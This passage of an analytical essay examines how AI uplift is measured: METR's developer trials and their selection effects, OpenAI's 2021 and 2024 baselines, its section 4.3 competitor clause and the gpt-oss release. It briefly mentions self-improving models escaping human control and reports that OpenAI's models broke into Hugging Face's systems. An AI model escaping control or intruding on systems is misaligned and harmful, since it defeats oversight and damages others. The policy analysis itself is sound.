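Besides money, a small developer needs the best existing model without its safeguards to measure marginal uplift fairly, and that model usually belongs to a competitor. If the developer uses the public version, refusals will hold back the comparison group, as they held back some of RAND's teams, and the developer will overestimate how much its own model adds. It could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model itself, but the best open-weight model may be weaker than the best closed one, which would cause the same error. Hong and colleagues did have models from three companies with classifiers switched off, in a trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum.

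Each extra trial also teaches a new set of participants about dangerous biology. OpenAI kept its sample small partly for this reason, and noted that other developers' trials expose still more people.

Developers could reduce the cost of the no-AI group and the existing-model group by sharing them. If several developers tested their models at the same time against the same two groups, each would pay for its own group and a share of those two. Four developers would need twelve groups if they ran separate three-group trials, but only six if they shared. They would have to agree on tasks, marking and dates. A company whose model was ready four months later would have to wait for the next round, run its own trial, or compare its results with outdated control data.

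## When participants will not work without AI: METR's developer trials

METR ran two trials of software developers with a no-AI condition, and by early 2026 it no longer trusted the results of the second. Many developers did not want to work without AI at all. This is a harder problem than AI leaking into a biology control group, because leakage still leaves researchers with a control group.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

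In early 2025, most published studies suggested that AI made programmers faster. Some used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes at real companies, but AI can raise those counts without anybody getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

To avoid both weaknesses, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks they planned to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid $150 an hour.

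On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought AI would not help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use chatbots or AI autocomplete but could still use search engines, some of which use AI.

Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people could not distort the comparison much. This also meant that participants had to accept doing about half of their tasks without AI.

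The measure was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. The developers had forecast −24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning forecast −39% and −38%. The measured value was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), so the developers were slower with AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

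The interval only just excludes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers is moderate. The evidence against the forecasts is much stronger, since all of them lie far outside the interval. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result does not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models helping in this one.

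### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the estimates.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
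|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The returning developers' estimate is well below the 2025 figure, but six of the original 16 did not return, possibly because they disliked working without AI.

METR thinks this kind of selection is the main problem with the data. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, although the pay cut probably contributed.

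There were smaller problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The quality of the work sometimes differed between the two conditions. Developers who did other things while AI agents worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and expects the selection effects to get worse as models improve.

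### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each. The developer is unwilling to do those four by hand, so submits only the first six.

A year later, AI is better. The same four tasks now take half an hour each, and two more have dropped to one hour. The developer submits the remaining four, which still take 3.6 hours.

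| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, all ten tasks | 40 | 25.6 | −36% |
| First year, six submitted tasks | 24 | 21.6 | −10% |
| Second year, all ten tasks | 40 | 18.4 | −54% |
| Second year, four submitted tasks | 16 | 14.4 | −10% |

The trial's estimate is the same in both years, although the true saving has grown by half. The estimate is correct for the submitted tasks, so recruiting more people would only narrow the interval around −10%. The set of tasks changed between the two years, even though the no-AI condition stayed the same.

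The example is extreme because the developer withholds every task with a large gain. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of its developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, and they resemble the staff of AI companies more than the participants do. If developers had logged the tasks they held back and their forecasts for them, METR could have estimated how much was missing, although the forecasts in the first trial were badly wrong.

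Higher pay might bring some of these people and tasks back, and METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials at higher rates. But such trials cost more as AI improves, because people take on work that would be very slow by hand. If 400 tasks done without AI take two hours each, they cost $40,000 at $50 an hour. At 20 hours each, they cost $400,000, or $1.2 million at the original rate of $150 an hour.

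### Why AI companies' thresholds need this comparison

Several safety frameworks treat AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in itself, because abilities could then grow faster than a company can build safeguards. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for this danger, a company has to know how fast research would go without the model. OpenAI's threshold refers to its researchers in 2024, and Anthropic's refers to a "dramatic acceleration"; later sections describe both.

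In the example above, suppose a company must tighten its safeguards once AI makes its engineers 1.5 times as fast. The true figure is 40 ÷ 25.6, or about 1.56, in the first year and about 2.17 in the second. The trial puts it at 1.11 in both years, so the company would think it was well below the threshold. Volunteers who openly decline to take part can thus make AI's effect look smaller than it is, as volunteers who secretly use AI can in the biology trials.

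METR's research list from early December 2026 and its late-November list of less polished work, *Notes*, include no later developer trial with a no-AI condition. Researchers have turned to substitutes for that condition, which differ in how well they stay fixed.

### An older model as the comparison

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for adapting an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. METR published the paper as a note, which gets less review than its main research.

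This design solves much of the recruitment problem. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants don't choose the tasks, so they can't withhold any. But the design is less realistic, since we can learn little about research as a whole from one well-defined task.

Like the biology trials that compare only two models, the pilot does not measure how much the older model already helped. If Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed compared with working by hand, then Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as working by hand on this task, but no trial has reliably measured the effect of Opus 4.6.

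Opus 4.6 would be a dated snapshot if METR used it as the baseline in every later trial. If each trial instead used the previous year's best model, the baseline would drift, as it does when companies compare each release with the one before. Even if METR kept Opus 4.6, Anthropic could withdraw it, since it is a closed model. An open-weight model would reduce that risk. Better software around Opus 4.6 would also make it more useful than it was at release. In a few years, participants may find working with it as tedious as some developers now find working without AI.

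### Records of earlier work

Comparing current progress with past performance doesn't require anyone to work without AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic over 11 weeks that year and interviewed about 15 of its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central figure, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

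Old scores stay the same, but the historical rate analysts calculate from them depends on their choices. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A threshold at 1.5 or 2 would be inside that range. Outsiders can't determine which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

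Programmers were also using AI tools throughout the comparison period, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If these tools already helped Anthropic, the ratio understates the total effect of AI. METR's first trial suggests that the help may have been small in early 2025, at least for experienced developers on familiar code.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

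Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have at least doubled researchers' output, if each line is as good and as concise as before, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The years 2021–2024 are a better baseline because most of that period precedes coding agents, but the comparison relies on lines of code, the kind of measure that the first trial avoided.

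Economists can also compare firms that adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this for 718 firms and found that coding productivity rose, but code review became a bottleneck, so output rose less. Such studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but the comparison group of firms that have not yet adopted it shrinks as more firms do.

### Estimating the hours by hand

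The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed unit, the hours an engineer of 2022 would need without AI. Researchers would use only tasks that people have already done under timed conditions and that have not entered AI training data. The recorded times can't change, so this is close to an ideal dated snapshot. But the supply of such tasks is limited, and it is hard to add more when few people will work without AI.

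Other researchers use AI models to estimate how long work would take without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex code. The method comes from Amy Deng's work for METR (2026) on 5,305 transcripts of its staff using a coding agent. Newer models would give different estimates, so the estimating models have to stay fixed too, and someone still has to check the estimates against real human times.

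Deng treats the time saved as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people with AI do things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 by hand, and the chart is worth about as much as two hours of ordinary work. AI made that task 20 times as fast but made the hour only twice as valuable. The chart is not on the researcher's old list of tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. In the companion post, METR (2026) expects estimates from old tasks to fall below the true gain in principle. A company that wants a fixed comparison therefore has to specify which tasks it holds fixed, as well as which tools.

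### Asking people

Surveys are cheap, and companies can run them in-house. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey and the trial covered different groups and used different measures, but METR itself doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest answers.

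In a survey, the baseline is each respondent's idea of working without AI. These respondents had programmed for 12 years on average and used AI for 19 months, so most could remember working without it. People who learned to program with AI will have to guess what that is like.

Self-reported productivity gains can also rise quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had given half that figure for Mythos 5. Individual productivity and the pace of model improvement are different quantities, so 12 and 1.9 need not contradict each other, but thresholds on them would give very different warnings.

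In February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey in arguing that risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher would trade 30% of the team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its headcount, to keep coding agents for three months. METR's respondents said they would sacrifice a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. Nobody in either survey had to carry out the trade. METR suggests actually taking away people's AI access for a month, with some probability. That would bring back a no-AI condition, and the payment people demanded would show how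 much running one now costs.

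## OpenAI's 2021 baseline and its open-weight release

A company can avoid recruiting people to work without AI by writing a past year into its rules and comparing every model with that year. Several thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), work this way. The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

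Each kind has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it would open a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development.

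### Which thresholds have a date

| Ability | Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Biological and chemical | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Nothing stated |
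| Cybersecurity | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to attacks on a large scale | Present conditions, undated |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Nothing stated |
| Self-improvement | High | Help as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
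| Self-improvement | Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time for several months | The pace of progress in 2024 |

Chatbots were not yet common in 2021, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, in 2021, so read literally, the baseline includes GPT-3. It would have helped a novice very little. "Unlimited access" probably matters more, because the baseline assumes a novice who can use every tool of 2021, while a real novice would have found only some of them. This makes the baseline stronger and the measured uplift smaller, but the baseline stays fixed.

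OpenAI also uses 2021 as the baseline for deciding which abilities to track. A risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using the tools that existed then. An outcome can be net new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could achieve it, so something that experts could already do counts as net new if novices could not.

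By 2027, five companies might sell models that can guide a novice through the same dangerous task. If those models counted as existing tools, the outcome would no longer be net new, and OpenAI could stop tracking the ability just as it became widespread. The criterion prevents this by excluding frontier AI. The year is less firm in the criterion than in the High threshold, because OpenAI gives it only as an example ("e.g., available as of 2021"). Cheaper laboratory equipment sold since 2021 could arguably count as an existing tool under the criterion, but not under the threshold.

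The 2024 baseline for self-improvement is also a dated snapshot, but not a pre-AI one. Researchers at OpenAI already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024, so the baseline includes any help those tools gave. It also refers to particular people. Someone who joined the company in 2026 has no 2024 baseline there, and nobody can now measure one for the people who have stayed.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a number that depends on how one dates a model. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Its example of the faster pace, a fifth of the original time, is four weeks, which implies the step took about 20 weeks. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 about 14 weeks later, and released o3 about 31 weeks after the preview. A fifth of the time to the announcement is about three weeks, and a fifth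 of the time to the release is about six.

OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, for good reason. If "several months" means 16 weeks, the company would have completed four generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. At the pace of 2024, that much progress would have taken 80 weeks. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning. It needs no baseline date because it does not depend on how fast anybody worked before.

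The same is true of most of the cybersecurity thresholds. A test of whether a model can do something without human help has no comparison group, so released models cannot raise its baseline. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the finding entirely in terms of what the model can do with the right tools and access, so a competitor's release of an equally able model the week before would not have changed it.

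The High cyber threshold is weaker in this respect because it refers to "existing bottlenecks". If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, a lawyer could argue that a later one removes nothing. OpenAI's examples reduce the problem because they describe abilities, such as automating an entire attack on "reasonably hardened" targets. But what counts as reasonably hardened can also change. If defenders use AI to improve their systems, a model that could break into such a target in 2025 may fail against one in 2027. That change would be appropriate as long as most real targets had improved too.

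### Evidence in place of 2021

Nobody can recreate the conditions of 2021 for a test, for the same reasons that AI leaks into present-day control groups. OpenAI relies instead on automated tests run on the model alone, and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages from the first idea to release, including solving laboratory problems. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the results. It can ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation, and decides by "holistic judgment".

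The tests have no control group, so a score measures how well a model answers but not what a novice could have found out in 2021. Someone has to estimate that from memory or expertise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, shows roughly how. Its example for the 2021 threshold is information that resembles what a person would get by talking to an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. In practice, then, the internet and manuals stand in for the tools of 2021.

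In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, became the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. In its system card, OpenAI described the classification as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The evidence came mainly from the model's own test results and experts' assessments, not from a trial comparing novices who used ChatGPT agent with novices limited to older tools.

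OpenAI has since described this as a general practice. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not prove the model has reached it. A low score can therefore clear a model, while a high score leads to safeguards whether or not anybody has measured the uplift.

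In the ChatGPT agent decision, the 2021 date mattered more as a limit on what OpenAI could argue than as a measurement. With a later baseline that included AI models, the company could have argued that its own earlier models, or a competitor's, already gave a novice much of the same help. That argument is irrelevant when the baseline is 2021.

A trial with a present-day control group could still show that a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, which is measured against 2021, but a low result wouldn't rule that out. Suppose that 3% of novices with only today's internet succeed at a task, and 9% of novices with a new model do. The measured ratio is 3. If better videos and some AI-written web pages have helped today's control group, the rate in 2021 was lower, perhaps 2%, and the ratio against 2021 would be 4.5. The trial therefore gives a lower bound on the uplift over 2021. The bound fails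 if people have become worse at working without AI, because the 2021 rate could then have been above 3%.

The 2021 baseline also affects how to read the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran in the same summer with a control group that had the internet of 2025. The trial found no gain on its main measure, which is reason to doubt that the leading models of that time met OpenAI's threshold. But the upper end of its interval was a ratio of 2.62, even before any allowance for changes since 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4 study, published in January 2024, has an earlier control group, but its volunteers only wrote answers.

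OpenAI also treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better software and techniques can later get more out of the model. With a fixed baseline, a model that the company cleared one year could therefore reach High the next without any change to its parameters. The company has committed to reassessing models as techniques improve. Acting on a reassessment is easier for a closed model, which the company can restrict, than for one whose parameters it has published.

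### Section 4.3

A fixed date becomes a greater burden on a company as time passes. Once most leading models can do what the tools of 2021 could not, nearly every new one is High and needs safeguards, which can be expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced that summer takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the work it monitors.

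Section 4.3 of the framework gives OpenAI a way to reduce this cost. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the level of safeguards that it requires for that ability. Its reasoning is that the release would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI could reduce risk through its own safeguards. The company has to "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened, and it may act only if it:

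- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this

The first Preparedness Framework (2023) had no such provision. Anthropic's policy has an equivalent. OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restates the conditions in plainer language and puts the confirmation first.

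Section 4.3 changes the safeguards but not the classification. A model that gives a novice meaningful help compared with 2021 is still classified as High after a competitor's release, and OpenAI still has to publish that finding. This is better than letting the threshold move, because readers could see both the danger and the company's decision to tolerate more of it.

Under section 4.2, which covers ordinary releases, the Safety Advisory Group considers several factors when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. These include the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach section 4.3's conditions to this provision, so a competitor's lax release could affect the group's view of what is sufficient without any announcement. Present conditions can therefore influence how much protection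 the framework requires, even though it uses a 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous.

The condition about staying more protective sets a floor, but a low one. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests, and two careful companies each stop 95%. One careful company cuts to 60%, the other responds by cutting to 55%, and the first then cuts to 52%. Neither breaks the condition, because both still stop more than the careless developer does. If a new company releases a model that stops only 20%, the floor falls to 20%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent these cuts, and that depends heavily on whether a company can assess overall risk accurately.

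Outsiders would also have trouble checking a company's claim to be more protective than other developers. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and complained that its sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. Without one, it is hard to tell how far a company has lowered its safeguards or how much stronger they remain than another developer's.

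### Three judgements about a competitor

Williams and colleagues break the reasoning behind such provisions into three steps. The company has to decide whether another model has crossed a threshold, whether that model lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. They note that companies' frameworks don't explain how to carry out these steps or deal with the difficulties.

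Companies have trouble telling whether a competitor's model has crossed a threshold because they have trouble telling even with their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. Public claims about a competitor's model may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that are not comparable. Cooperation can sometimes help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

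If OpenAI can't rule out that its own model is High, it treats the model as High and adds safeguards. But applying the same standard to a competitor's model could help to justify removing safeguards. "Rigorously confirm" therefore has to mean much stronger evidence than OpenAI had about its own model in July 2025.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside a company. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep them secret for security or commercial reasons, that a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them, and that different techniques can work equally well. They add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to assess even their own safeguards. A company that looks only at public evidence will tend to underestimate its competitors' precautions, and commercial pressure encourages this error.

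In late 2026 OpenAI made much the same point while arguing for shared safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI cited the pause as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Without this knowledge, it can hardly confirm rigorously that a competitor with a closed model has weaker safeguards. The pause also suggests that, in a year of serious security incidents, OpenAI responded to uncertainty about its rivals by adding precautions. It does not appear to have announced any reduction under section 4.3.

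The last step requires a company to judge whether an increase in total risk is "meaningful", a term OpenAI does not define. Errors at the three steps also compound. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right at each step, it has about a 51% chance of being right at all three. At 90% per step, the chance is about 73%.

### When total risk stays the same

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for misuse risk to stay unchanged when models are equally capable: users know about the riskier model, can switch easily and gain nothing from combining models.

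A simple example shows how much depends on awareness and switching. Suppose 100 would-be attackers each succeed 10% of the time if they get help from a model. The competitor's safeguards stop half of attempts. OpenAI's stop 95% at first, then 60% after the company loosens them. Attackers who are stopped give up.

| Which model attackers use | Expected successes when OpenAI stops 95% | Expected successes when OpenAI stops 60% |
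|---|---|---|
| All use the competitor's | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 use the competitor's, 60 use OpenAI's | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| All use OpenAI's | 0.5 | 4.0 |

OpenAI's argument is correct in the top row, where everybody already knows about the weaker model and uses it. The number of successes almost doubles in the middle row and rises eightfold in the bottom row. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's in all three rows, so keeping them that way does not guarantee that total risk stays level. To know which row matches reality, OpenAI would need to know which models attackers use, but its monitoring covers only people who use its models.

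Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not realise a model can help them, especially if there is no public information about its dangerous abilities. An attacker may choose a famous model over a riskier one. They think switching between models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be difficult, because the user may need powerful hardware and the skill to set it up.

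Attackers can also gain by combining models. Williams and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2024) on misusing combinations of safe models. Suppose a task has two stages, and one model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first and a 20% chance of completing the second, while another model gives the reverse. Either model alone gives a 16% chance of completing both stages, but using each for its stronger stage gives a 64% chance. In that case, a competitor's lax safeguards are a reason for OpenAI to keep its own, because attackers could use OpenAI's model for the stage where the competitor's is weak.

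Section 4.3 covers every tracked category, including self-improvement, where its reasoning is weakest. Part of the danger there is that a model escapes human control, and a second company's escaped model would add to that danger. Williams and colleagues note that several such models could increase it further by exchanging code or strategies.

A company that uses the provision might also increase its legal exposure. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that has recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor will find it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI requires of itself would become part of the evidence. This gives the company a reason to use section 4.3 rarely and to prefer the less visible route through section 4.2.

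### gpt-oss and the open-weight comparison

In August 2025, less than three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss. Under the framework, publishing a model's parameters can require a new assessment. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss had reached the High threshold, and whether it would add much to what open-weight models could already do.

To judge whether gpt-oss reached High, OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with its closed model o3, which it had already placed below High in biology and cybersecurity. It found that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on tests in both areas. The 2021 baseline was involved only indirectly, because OpenAI had judged o3 against the 2021 threshold, largely through tests with no 2021 control group. Any error about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. The margin by which o3 fell below High may also have been small. In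 April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology, but three months later it was no longer sure.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against leading open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. In the research paper that accompanied the release, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier of open-weight models. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

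Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models avoids much of the guesswork that Williams and colleagues describe. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a competitor's press release. The developer's safeguards also matter less, because users can remove them. The argument for release is stronger than it would be if the comparison were with a closed model, because nobody can recall the Chinese models, and holding gpt-oss back would not have taken their abilities away from anyone.

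The next developer could make the same argument by comparing its model with gpt-oss. With a 2021 anchor, OpenAI would have asked how much better a novice does with gpt-oss than with the tools of 2021, and how much of that gain open-weight models had already provided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's success rate was 2% in 2021, is 3.5% with the best existing open-weight model and is 3.7% with the new one. The marginal uplift is 1.06, which sounds negligible, but the anchored uplift is 1.85. If the limit were twice the 2021 rate, or 4%, the release would pass, but the next open-weight developer could raise the rate by only about 8%, from 3.7% to 4%.

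OpenAI's High threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it, so a series of open-weight releases could approach it without any published finding revealing this. When one crossed it, the previous model would be only slightly less capable, and that model could not be recalled. If OpenAI had published an estimate of gpt-oss's distance from the threshold, later developers would know how much room was left. The estimate would have been rough, since nobody has a sound measurement of the 2021 rate.

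Equally capable models can also differ in how many people can run them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre graphics card, while R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need far more hardware. Some people who could not have run the Chinese models could therefore run this one. In the terms of Williams and colleagues, the release lowered the cost of switching. In the simple model of yearly risk, gpt-oss could raise the number of attempts, which comparisons of test scores don't measure, even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

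OpenAI's practice with gpt-oss was still more careful than a marginal comparison alone, because the release also had to stay below the High threshold. The company could not have justified a model above that threshold just by pointing to an equally dangerous one from DeepSeek, except under section 4.3, which would have required it to publish the decision and keep stronger safeguards than DeepSeek's. It is hard to see how any open-weight developer could meet the safeguard requirement, since users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

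### The documents of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new *Frontier Governance Framework* applied relevant parts of it to laws in California and the European Union. The new document defines severe harm more broadly, to include risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. It replaces High and Critical with numbered tiers.

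OpenAI's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons keep the 2021 baseline almost word for word. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date. The two descriptions would have been consistent in 2021. By 2026 search engines gave AI answers, so a model might fit both tiers by offering little more than a search engine but much more than the tools of 2021. OpenAI could remove the conflict by dating the Tier 1 comparison to 2021.

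The cyber tiers still have no dates. The new document covers self-improvement under loss of control and compares models with people instead of using the 2024 baseline for self-improvement, which still applies under the Preparedness Framework. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and a Tier 3 model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. OpenAI does not specify whether the experts have AI tools. If they do, the human baseline will rise as the tools improve.

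The governance framework's passages on accepting remaining risk require safety margins and a written justification that states the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. They do not mention competitors' weaker safeguards, but a competitor's release could still affect the analysis because OpenAI draws on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models.

OpenAI announced in August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, that it would develop its Preparedness Framework further to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together. The announcement included no new thresholds or baselines. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023, although section 4.3 was new in 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI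 risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from training to deployment, but the company does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, the announcement linked to the April 2025 framework and itself set out the safeguards for critical abilities. OpenAI had not promised an update, but this shows the limits of a fixed baseline in a voluntary policy. OpenAI's leadership can approve changes to the framework, including to its 2021 baseline, and the company has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

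OpenAI's newest proposal has no dated baseline that would carry over. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman favour setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

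A limit on perplexity could work like an absolute cap on ability, since other companies' releases would not change a model's score. But Altman and Brockman also want the limits to be adjustable as trust in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop. People's abilities already depend partly on AI tools, so a limit set relative to those abilities could rise with each release unless the standard specifies which people it means and what tools they have.

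## Anthropic's 2023 baseline and its reports on overall risk

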